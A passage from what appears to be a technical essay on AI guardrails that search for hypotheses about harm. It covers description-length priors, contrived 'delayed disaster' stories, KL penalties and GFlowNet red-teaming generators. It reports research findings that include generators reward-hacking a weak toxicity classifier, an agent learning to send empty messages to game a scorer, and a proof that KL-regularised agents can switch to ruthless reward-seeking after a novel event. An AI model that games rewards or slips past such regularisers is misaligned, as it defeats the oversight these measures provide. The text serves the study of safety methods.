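Under a description-length prior, which halves with every extra bit, the delayed disaster pays for its extra clause. Suppose the clause takes 20 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. The odds of the delayed disaster against the ordinary theory are then 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the ordinary theory has a posterior near 1 and a harm probability of 0.001, the joint scores are

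ordinary theory: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

delayed disaster: 2⁻²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.000001

The ordinary theory wins by a factor of about a thousand, as it should.

This protection depends on the language in which the developers measure length. In a language with a short symbol for "and then disaster", the clause might take 5 bits, and the odds would be 1 in 32. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows an extreme case using AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any fixed pattern of behaviour, however silly, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that matches AIXI's ordinary predictions as long as the agent keeps to the pattern, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a prior that heavily favours this environment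 but leaves some weight for every other. With one setting of their formula, the punishing environment has 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary predictions have 1 per cent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so AIXI expects less than 0.01 from deviating, and it keeps to the pattern whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it does, it sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary world, so the 99 per cent weight never changes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version in which every environment has its own punishing counterpart.

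For pure prediction, the choice of language matters much less. Switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, so it causes only a limited number of wrong predictions before the data outweigh its effect. But an action that nobody takes produces no data. A guardrail has the same problem, because a blocked deletion never produces the harmless outcome that would refute the story. Leike and Hutter mention added exploration as a remedy for AIXI, but for a guardrail this would mean allowing actions it rates as dangerous.

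Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still label harmless actions as harmful. They prove that the true theory eventually dominates, but the proof assumes that no two theories assign the same probabilities to all observations, which rules out the delayed disaster. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If an administrator deletes a folder like this one and nothing happens, stories in which such deletions cause harm lose support, though the agent learns little about actions that the mentor never demonstrates.

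### Giving plausibility too little weight

The ordinary theory won above because the joint score counts plausibility in full. Developers may be tempted to count it for less. A reward of one in a million teaches a generator almost nothing, so they might raise plausibility to a power below 1, which is called tempering, to make unusual hypotheses worth exploring. In logarithms, the reward then looks like a routine weighted sum:

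log reward = log harm + 0.4 × log plausibility

With a weight of 0.4, the ordinary theory still scores 0.001, because 1 to any power is 1. The delayed disaster now scores 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, so it wins.

If the ordinary harm probability is 0.001, a certain disaster with L extra bits wins whenever the plausibility weight times L is less than about 10, because 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001. A 20-bit story therefore wins at any weight below about 0.5. Contrived stories also win more easily as actions get safer. If the ordinary theory gives a harm probability of one in ten million, the delayed disaster wins even when plausibility counts in full.

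A hypothesis that ranks first in the search does not by itself block the action. If the guardrail recalculates the joint score with the full posterior, the delayed disaster scores one in a million and the deletion goes ahead. But the search has spent its effort on a story that could be told about any action, and it may have missed H4, the yearly accounting program. The guardrail makes an outright error if it treats the tempered 0.004 as a probability.

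### Thirty thousand small stories

A generator can also fill its output with contrived stories when the weight is exactly right, if there are enough of them. Suppose five of the 20 bits encode the claim that deleting the folder triggers a disaster, and the other fifteen select one of 32 culprits, one of 32 mechanisms and one of 32 consequences. That makes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different stories. Each has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ relative to the ordinary theory, so their combined weight is 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031.

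A generative flow network samples in proportion to the joint score. The contrived stories' joint scores add up to 0.031, while the ordinary theory scores 0.001, so the network draws a contrived story about 97 per cent of the time, even though each one has only a thousandth of the ordinary theory's score.

The sampler is working correctly. Under this prior, the probability that the deletion causes harm is about 3 per cent, and if harm occurs, one of these stories is almost certainly the reason. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching at a low temperature, which amounts to raising the joint score to a power above 1. Squaring it would reverse the proportions, so that the ordinary theory made up 97 per cent of the samples. The output would look much more sensible, but the probability of harm would still be about 3 per cent, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.02 would still have to block the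 deletion.

The fault lies in the prior, which assigns a probability of 1 in 32 to "this action triggers a disaster" before anyone adds a detail, and would do the same for renaming a file. People know this is far too high because they have seen so many new actions turn out harmless, but that record doesn't affect the probability of a separate story about each action. A better prior would include a disaster rate shared by new actions. If the developers start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and 1,000 new actions then turn out harmless, the estimate for the next one is 1 in 1,002. The contrived stories would then share a weight of about 0.001, the average harm probability would be about 0.002, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. The sampler would still draw a contrived story about half the time. The estimate also depends on how similar the past actions are to the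 new one, since a thousand harmless file deletions reveal little about shutting down a power station.

### Probable, natural and convincing

Even with a good prior, the evaluator can go wrong by measuring something else that people also call plausible. A hypothesis is *probable* if it has a high posterior, which is what the joint score needs. Its text is *natural* if a reference model gives the wording a high probability. The hypothesis is *convincing* if it makes a reader believe it.

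Naturalness is easy to compute, so it is an attractive substitute for plausibility in a generator's reward. But it measures how typical a text is, not how probable its claim is. "The folder holds the only copies" and "The folder does not hold the only copies" are about equally natural, yet their posteriors must add up to 1. The story of the resentful employee in H5 is natural because people have written so many like it. In his February 2024 post, Bengio draws a similar contrast between a language model, which imitates the text it has read, and a system that explains data. A conspiracy theory can be typical text, but if an explanation contradicts the data, its likelihood is close to zero, and so is its posterior.

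How convincing a story is can even move in the opposite direction from its probability. A basic rule of probability says that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because whenever A and B are both true, A is true. Adding a detail to a story can therefore never make the story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise, an error they call the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The typical answers were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood.

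Experts made the same error. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group, mostly professional analysts, put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. In a medical test, doctors judged a rare symptom together with a typical one more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91 per cent of cases.

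An added detail has to fit the story to make it seem more likely. When students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58 per cent chose the longer statement as more likely. When the longer statement gave someone else's age, only 29 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second.

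They also describe which motives make an act seem more likely. In one test, students considered it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. A motive has this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely by itself and would not have occurred to the reader. These conditions could serve as instructions for writing contrived hypotheses. In H5, for example, there might be a 10 per cent chance that a former employee with access to the servers bears a grudge, a 5 per cent chance that such a person left a destructive script, and a 20 per cent chance that deleting this folder would set the script off. Each part makes the next easier to believe, but the probability that all three are true is 0.001.

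A detail can make a hypothesis more credible when it explains the evidence. If the accounting program runs once a year, that explains why the log shows no activity for eleven months, so this detail can make H4 more probable than a rival that doesn't explain the gap. H4 still can't be more probable than the broader claim that some program needs the folder.

Some psychologists object that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that many participants may not have been thinking of mathematical probability. That may account for part of the effect, but Tversky and Kahneman also found it in a betting game that never used the word. Students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65 per cent picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence looks more typical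 of a mostly green die, but it can't be more likely because it contains the shorter one.

If the objection is right and people use "plausible" to mean that a story is coherent, a language model trained on their writing and ratings may do the same when a developer asks it how plausible a hypothesis is. People make the error much less often when asked about counts instead of probabilities, so it may be better to ask the model in how many of 10,000 similar companies H5 would be true. Developers can also have the estimator score the bare claim and the detailed version separately, and reject the scores if the detailed version gets the higher one.

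### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the harm score is a number of deaths and not a probability, contrived stories gain another advantage, because huge numbers can be written with few digits. Changing 10⁹ deaths to 10⁹⁹ adds one digit, or a little over three bits. This makes the prior ten times smaller but multiplies the stakes by 10⁹⁰.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is absurdly improbable, but the number, though very short to define, is so large that multiplying it by the probability still leaves an enormous expected death toll. Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller figures in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for a wallet worth one such day. Pascal thinks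 there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, calculates an expected gain of nearly 100 days, and hands over the wallet.

This problem can arise even when no one makes a threat. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives every computable environment some probability and whose utility (its measure of how good an outcome is) has no upper limit. He constructs a series of environments that fit everything the agent has seen and whose utility grows faster than their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility are then 1 or more, so the sum is infinite or undefined. The same holds for unlimited harm, so such an agent can't use expected harm to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an earlier paper (2007), shows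 that expected values converge for a computable utility function exactly when the function is bounded.

This is the main case for bounding harm, which de Blanc calls perhaps the simplest solution. Bengio's guardrail already does this, because it treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. A story with a posterior of one in a million can then add at most one in a million to the average. The bound doesn't help against tempering or large numbers of stories, since harm never went above 1 in either example.

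A bound also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a devil who offers a dying man a series of trades. Each one multiplies his remaining years of happy life by ten and lowers his chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them he has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. Anyone who rejects that result must either refuse some trade, however large the gain, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Those who accept it hold a view that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls fanaticism, which says that for any bad outcome, even a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse.

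If a bounded harm score reaches its maximum at a million deaths, it rates a 5 per cent risk of killing a million people as worse than a 4.9 per cent risk of killing everyone on Earth. A guardrail that can only block or allow would block both, so it avoids the worst of this problem, but a system that had to choose between them would wrongly choose the risk to everyone. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less.

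Another defence is for the guardrail to compare the risk with and without the proposed action. This relies on contrived stories having mirror images. For example, the resentful employee might instead have written a script that wipes the servers *unless* somebody deletes the folder by Friday. If this story is as probable as H5, the risk from the employee is the same whether the folder is deleted or kept. A harm-seeking generator won't produce the mirror image, because its reward covers only harm from the proposed action. The comparison would cancel the pair but keep H4, since nothing suggests that an accounting program would fail if its ledgers were kept. Yudkowsky worries that such pairs may not cancel exactly, and that with vast stakes even a minute difference in probability would decide the matter. If harm is bounded, such a difference has little effect on the expected harm.

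People can also easily dismiss a real warning as a mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that a similar attitude may have been behind NASA's disdain for the engineers who raised concerns about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper argues that the mugging objection has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same argument applies to H4, whose posterior is 0.019, but not to a delayed disaster with a probability of one in a million.

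### What a probability floor can hide

A more direct defence is to ignore every hypothesis whose probability falls below some floor. This would remove both the mugger and all 32,768 delayed disasters. Regulators do something similar when they disregard an added cancer risk of less than one in a million, and the general idea is called the *de minimis* principle.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) objects to ignoring small risks because they add up. If a guardrail ignores risks below one in a million and checks a million actions a day, each with a real risk just under that threshold, the company should expect about one disaster a day. Applying the threshold to the total risk instead would require predicting every later decision that adds to it, which nobody can do. The risk analysts Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge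 threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) examines their defence.

The result also depends on how finely the generator divides its hypotheses, a problem that Beckstead and Thomas raise for outcomes in general. If H4 comes in 19 equally likely versions, one for each ledger the program might read first, each version has a posterior of 0.001. A floor of 0.01 then removes a hazard that it would have kept as a single hypothesis. Combining contrived stories can have the opposite effect. Each delayed disaster is far below the floor, but "deleting this folder triggers some disaster" has a posterior of 0.03 and passes. A generator rewarded for harm would have a strong incentive to write the vague version.

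Beckstead and Thomas describe a way to avoid this dependence by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. But if that total is 1 per cent, the guardrail ignores a 0.9 per cent chance of even the worst catastrophe.

A floor also assumes that very small estimates are accurate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

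P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. With a floor of one in ten million, the guardrail would discard the hazard because the reported figure is below the floor, although the total risk is ten times the floor. Ord and colleagues consider even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw optimistic, because estimates based on retractions suggest that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers have serious flaws. A learned plausibility estimator is probably wrong more often than that.

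A second, independent estimate reduces the danger, because both would have to be wrong. Developers should also apply the correction only once, to the overall risk of the action. If they added one in a million to each of the 32,768 delayed disasters, the total would be back at 3 per cent.

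## Building plausibility into the generator's reward

A probability floor takes effect only after the generator has written its hypotheses. Developers can discourage it from writing contrived ones by building plausibility into its reward. They can use a penalty, which lowers the reward as the output becomes less plausible, or a filter, which cancels the reward for any output that falls short of some standard.

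### What a KL penalty teaches

The most common price is the KL penalty. Its reference is usually a language model, but suppose, generously, that the reference is plausibility itself. Let G(h) be the probability that the generator writes hypothesis h, P(h) the plausibility of h, and harm(h) the harm probability that h assigns to the action. Training then maximises

Σ G(h) × harm(h) − λ × Σ G(h) × log(G(h) / P(h))

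The first sum is the average harm, the second is the KL divergence of G from P, and λ is the penalty per nat of divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which generator does best under this objective. Call it G*:

G*(h) = P(h) × exp(harm(h) / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why G* is best, take logarithms and solve for the harm:

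harm(h) = λ × log(G*(h) / P(h)) + λ × log Z

Now put the right-hand side in place of harm(h) in the objective. P cancels out, which leaves

λ × log Z − λ × KL(G‖G*)

The generator doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero if G equals G* and negative otherwise, so G* is the best generator. Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which P is the prior and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. With no penalty, the best generator writes only the most harmful hypothesis, which in the server example is H5, the hidden script.

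### How large the penalty has to be

The exponential makes the result very sensitive to λ. Take the delayed disaster from the previous section, with odds of 2⁻²⁰ against the ordinary theory and a harm of 1, while the ordinary theory has a harm of 0.001. Under G*, the generator writes the two in the ratio

2⁻²⁰ × exp(0.999 / λ)

The ratio reaches 1 when 0.999 / λ equals 20 × log 2, or about 13.86. The contrived story therefore takes over once λ falls below about 0.072, and it does so abruptly:

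| λ | Contrived story's share of the output |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.072 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

A large λ makes the generator mostly repeat what everyone already believes. For the five hypotheses about the backup folder, a generator with λ at 1 writes H4 (the yearly accounting program) less than 5 per cent of the time. H4 is the most frequent hypothesis only if λ is between about 0.034 and 0.25. H1 is the most frequent above that range, and H5 below it. At 0.1, H4 makes up 87 per cent of the output and H5 12 per cent. Developers couldn't calculate this range beforehand, because they would need to know the hypotheses they are searching for.

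Sometimes no value of λ works, because a penalty calculated from a bad prior can't correct that prior. If the 32,768 delayed disasters are added to the list as a group, with their combined weight of 0.031, they score higher than H4 at every λ because the group is both more plausible and more harmful.

Much of the sensitivity disappears if the developers reward the *logarithm* of the harm. Since exp(log harm / λ) is the same as harm to the power of 1/λ, the best generator becomes

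G*(h) = P(h) × harm(h)^(1/λ) / Z

With λ at 1, the generator samples in proportion to the joint score, so it again produces the delayed disaster about a thousand times less often. Korbak and colleagues do the same in their appendix, using the log probability that a text is inoffensive as the reward. Lowering λ to 0.4 ranks hypotheses exactly as the tempered reward with a plausibility weight of 0.4 did, so the contrived story again ranks first. Developers who want the output to reflect real probabilities therefore have to set λ to 1.

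### Collapse despite the penalty

The formula describes the best possible generator, which training may not produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimal generator does too, so in theory a penalised generator can't collapse onto a single answer. But a generator can come close to collapse and still score almost as well as the optimal one. In the server example, with harm as the reward and λ at 0.1, the optimal generator scores 0.518. One that writes only H4 scores 0.9 − 0.1 × log(1/0.019), or 0.504, which is less than 3 per cent lower.

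*ARMOR* (2026), a study of language-model training, attributes this kind of failure to the direction of the KL divergence. The KL term penalizes a model for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for omitting text that is likely under it. A model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as they are already reasonably likely under the reference model.

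*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect in toy models that choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one. Training used a reward of 1 for a valid sequence and 0 for an invalid one, with a weak KL penalty (λ = 0.02). Afterwards, 99.6 per cent of the output was valid, but it had little variety and its divergence from the intended distribution was 5.86. Another model of the same kind had a divergence of only 0.95, although just 43 per cent of its output was valid. A developer who compared only success rates would therefore have chosen the model further from the intended distribution. The pattern was the same for all eight starting models.

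A generative flow network can have the same target but trains differently. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, describe the usual training rule, called trajectory balance. For text written from left to right, it minimises

(log Z + log G(x) − log R(x))²

where x is a text, R its reward, and Z a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible texts. If the expression is zero for every x, the network samples in proportion to the reward, as it should. The rule works on any text, including ones that another model wrote or that the network wrote long ago, so developers can keep training it on kinds of output it has stopped producing.

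### Rewarding natural text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, were the first to use generative flow networks to find failures in language models. Their generator, a small GPT-2 model, wrote prompts for a target model. A classifier then judged how toxic the target's responses were. The reward was

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

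T(x) is the toxicity probability, combined over five responses, and p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the prompt. The temperatures β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. Setting β to 0.1 raises the toxicity to the tenth power, so a prompt with a toxicity of 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the reward of an equally natural one with a toxicity of 1. Setting γ to 1 leaves the reference probability unchanged. This is the log-harm reward from above with λ = 0.1, except that the naturalness of the text replaces plausibility.

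The two factors were hard to balance. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts that all got nearly the highest possible toxicity score, but their log-likelihoods under the reference model were −83.09, −87.53 and −25.96. A network that follows this reward writes the third prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. The third prompt is more likely because it is more predictable word for word and because it is shorter (ten words against seventeen and sixteen), and each extra word lowers the probability.

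Such a factor would outweigh plausibility in a hypothesis search. The posteriors in the server example range from 0.70 to 0.001, a difference of about 6.6 nats. The three prompts, all valid sentences, differ by up to 62 nats. A generator with this reward would learn to write short, predictable sentences, regardless of what they claimed about the folder.

Lee and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a second stage. During the first stage, they saved every prompt with a toxicity above 0.7 and a log-likelihood above −100. They then trained the original generator to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them all equally. The three examples are all above the −100 threshold, so the large differences between them no longer matter. The second stage took two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. On one target, Gemma-2b-it, the second stage raised the share of successful prompts from 12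 to 85 per cent while keeping them varied.

They also tested ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the same target, but it produced practically the same prompt every time, and that prompt always failed on nine of the ten other models they tried.

Neither stage protects against a bad scorer. When the researchers trained the generator with a weaker toxicity classifier, it learned to write prompts that the classifier rated as successful even though the target had refused them. In four examples, the weak classifier gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while a better one gave 0.02 or less. The prompts were fluent, so the likelihood factor did not exclude them. Lee and colleagues say that the classifier still limits their method, and that real harm is often subjective and depends on context.

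### Filtering out gibberish

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of keeping a red-teaming generator's text natural. Its toxicity classifier, which stayed fixed during training, had the seemingly minor flaw of giving meaningless strings scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, well below the 0.5 that counts as a success. Yet a generator with no constraint on its text found no successful prompts.

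Kwon and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. Even a generator that sampled exactly in proportion to the score would have trouble, because meaningless strings far outnumber successful prompts. If there were a million meaningless strings scoring 0.25 for every successful prompt scoring 0.9, the generator would write a successful prompt about once in 280,000 attempts.

The researchers tried four reward designs, each with trajectory balance and with a contrastive loss of their own. The table shows the number of unique successes, which they counted by grouping similar prompts among 1,024 outputs:

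| Reward | Trajectory balance | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity alone | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity × reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity, with a threshold on the total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with a filter on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Adding any constraint at all made the largest difference, and switching from multiplying by the reference likelihood to filtering with a threshold made the second largest. Multiplying keeps the generator close to sentences the reference model would have written anyway. A threshold (the example given is −150) treats everything above it alike, but it still penalises long texts and rare words such as names.

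The token filter avoids most of that. It averages the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in a prompt (a token is a word or part of one) and nearly cancels the reward if the average is below a threshold. A threshold of about −10 worked well, but at −20 the filter let so much through that the generator again found nothing. Length matters less because the filter always averages seven tokens, and one strange name can't pull the average below the threshold by itself. This would be useful in a hypothesis search, where the most informative hypotheses name a particular program or file that somebody can check. A reward that discourages names would push the generator towards vague warnings.

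### Training without the total

The contrastive loss addresses a different problem. Trajectory balance has to learn Z, the total reward of all possible texts, and a poor estimate of it disturbs everything else. It is harder still to estimate if the scorer is learning too, because the total then keeps moving. Kwon and colleagues avoid it by comparing two texts at a time:

(log(G(x₁) / G(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂)))²

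Z is the same for both texts, so it cancels. In the server example, H4 has a joint score of 0.0171 and H3 has 0.0080, so the loss for this pair is zero when the generator writes H4 about 2.1 times as often as H3. Calculating the loss doesn't require the total score of all five hypotheses, 0.0308. The researchers prove that if every text has a positive reward and some chance of being written, the loss is zero for all pairs only when the generator samples in proportion to the reward. The loss therefore has the same ideal result as trajectory balance.

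Comparing pairs also makes it possible to ignore small differences in reward, which may be noise because the target model answers the same prompt differently each time. Noise pruning skips any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold. The main setup used a threshold of 0.5, which means one reward must be at least about 1.65 times the other. Pruning would skip the pair H1 and H5, whose joint scores are 0.0007 and 0.0010, but still compare each of them with H4. Skipping pairs doesn't change the ideal result as long as the remaining comparisons connect all the texts, directly or through other texts. With the token filter in place, pruning raised the number of unique successes from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 83 to 92 per cent.

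In the main comparison, averaged over three runs, the complete method found 134 unique successes, an earlier generative flow network found 18, and a standard reinforcement-learning method found 3, though all three succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A different toxicity classifier, not used in training, classified 94 per cent of the complete method's prompts as successful, so the generator had not merely learned the quirks of one scorer. The complete method did less well on other target models, succeeding about 15 per cent of the time on both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2.

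The number of unique successes depends on how one groups the prompts. For one run, three ways of grouping them gave counts of 107, 88 and 81. Many of the prompts also concerned the same broad kind of harm. Other generation methods did better on some measures of variety, such as the average difference between prompts.

An appendix to the paper weakens the case for comparing pairs. Replacing the learned Z with the current batch's mean gave 106 unique successes, and using the median gave 110, about as many as the contrastive loss without pruning. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer learning Z, and the main advantage of comparing pairs is that it allows pruning.

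Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, reached a similar conclusion about Z when they trained larger models, mostly on mathematics and programming. When they replaced the learned estimate with random numbers, average accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same (36.2 per cent against 35.6). In the published log of an earlier method that learned Z, 55 of the 421 training steps made extremely large adjustments, a sign of severe instability. Their own method uses a batch average and limits the effect of outliers. But a loss closely related to the contrastive one barely improved their model, so Kwon and colleagues' version may not work as well outside red-teaming.

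Kwon and colleagues say their method tolerates noisy scores but can't correct a classifier's biases, so if the classifier misses a category of harm, somebody has to improve the classifier. They also say they tested only single-message attacks.

### A natural sentence about an improbable event

These likelihood factors and filters all measure how natural the text is, so H5 passes every one. How much can the probability a language model gives a sentence differ from the probability of the event it describes?

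Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 language models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One sentence described an unusual but possible event, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket. The other described an impossible one, such as the car's brake giving it the ticket. "Brake" is more closely related to cars than "explorer" is, which led every model to give the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of such pairs. Increasing model size did not fix this, and smaller models often did better.

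The test covered only models that had not been further trained as assistants, and it measured the probability of sentences, not the models' answers to questions. A model that fails the test may still answer correctly, when asked, that brakes don't issue parking tickets. But a likelihood factor in a reward uses sentence probability, the measure that failed here. It could easily score H5 above H4, because a grudge, a hidden script and wiped servers often appear together in stories, whereas an accounting program has no obvious connection with a backup folder.

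*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that eight models gave to ordinary, rare, ungrammatical and nonsensical sentences, and found that they were not even a reliable guide to grammar. A likelihood filter can still catch gibberish, as the red-teaming results show, but it is too crude for subtler problems.

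A reference model also assigns a probability to one exact wording, but the plausibility of H4 doesn't depend on how many ways there are to say it. If there are a thousand equally natural ways to write H4, each gets about a thousandth of the total probability, while a stock phrase that people always write the same way keeps all of its probability.

It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of constraint. A token filter can remove gibberish, and the joint score can serve as the reward for everything that passes, with a plausibility estimate based on the claim rather than its wording. H5 then passes the filter and receives a reward of 0.001, compared with 0.0171 for H4. This works only if somebody can supply the plausibility estimate.

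### When the reference is a Bayesian predictor

An obvious candidate is a Bayesian model, which averages the predictions of every explanation, weighted by plausibility. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty towards such a model can fail even when the model computes this average exactly.

They study an AI agent that seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a Bayesian model of how trusted people behave. The trusted people would never do anything terrible, but the model can't be certain of that because it has seen them only in the situations that have come up so far.

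The proof uses the same idea as the delayed disaster. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, and a simple event E that has never happened, a second program can make the same predictions until E occurs and then predict ruthless reward-seeking. It needs only some extra code, say 20 bits, to describe the event, the goal and the switch. Because E has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so the second keeps 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight. Once E occurs, an agent can therefore seek reward ruthlessly for any length of time with a total divergence of about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

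If ruthless behaviour gains a reward of 1, the agent gains overall whenever λ is below about 0.072. This is the same threshold as at the beginning of the section, because the KL penalty for a delayed disaster is the same whether the disaster appears in a hypothesis or in the reference model's own predictions.

More training data helps very little. Some events stop being unprecedented, but another simple unprecedented event nearly always remains. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this, they suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

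Imitation training also controls the divergence in the wrong direction. It ensures that the model assigns a fair probability to whatever the trusted people do, but it doesn't ensure that the model assigns zero probability to what they would never do. If the model gives such an act a probability of one in a thousand and the agent commits it that often, the agent's divergence from the model is zero even though its divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

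The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model, as the reference. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Instead of a penalty on divergence from the reference, it had a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the scorer rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because once both sides had gone quiet, the reference model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

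A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to something the reference model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real behaviour than the budget suggests. Longer conversations had a lower divergence per token but at least as large a share of empty messages, so developers should look at the total divergence.

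A hypothesis generator could probably do something similar. The opening of a sabotage story may incur a large penalty, but after "a former employee hid a script", a language model assigns high probability to further details in the same vein, so they add little to the penalty. Averaging the penalty over the length of the text would let these details dilute the penalty for the opening.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof requires behaviour that is simple because it earns a lot of reward. Silence earned a lot of reward, but it was simple for other reasons. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and the researchers said in 2024 that systems were still too weak to show the full failure. Agents have become far more capable since. The researchers don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation, another common measure of distance.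 A KL penalty at least rules out actions that the reference would never take. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference model. It keeps all the explanations with enough posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations put an action at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00001, the model uses 0.00001. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those kept, an agent that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted people's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and the agent may have to ask for help often at first.

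The remedy suits an agent better than a hypothesis generator. Avoiding every doubtful action only makes an agent slow, but a generator that avoids every doubtful hypothesis will miss hazards. Suppose two plausibility estimators give H4 a posterior of 0.02, and a third, whose training data included no program that runs once a year, gives it 0.0001. Using the lowest value cuts H4's joint score from 0.018 to 0.00009, so the generator gets almost no reward for proposing it. The pessimistic rule would produce fewer spurious hypotheses but miss more real hazards, which Bengio considers the more dangerous error.

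## Limiting the search to hypotheses the evidence supports

A reward that combines plausibility with harm lets the generator trade one for the other. Developers can instead decide first which hypotheses are plausible enough to count, then act on the most harmful of those. Hypotheses that don't qualify have no influence, however much harm they predict. Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove three bounds on the true probability of harm, and the most useful one works this way. The proofs assume exact posteriors, so we assume for now that the plausibility estimator makes no mistakes.

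### Three bounds on the true risk

Call the true hypothesis h\*. All three bounds require h\* to be among the hypotheses and to have a prior above zero.

Proposition 3.3 covers the easiest case, in which every observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die, and no two hypotheses make identical predictions. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the highest joint score. Once there is enough data,

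P(harm | a, h\*) ≤ P(harm | a, ĥ)

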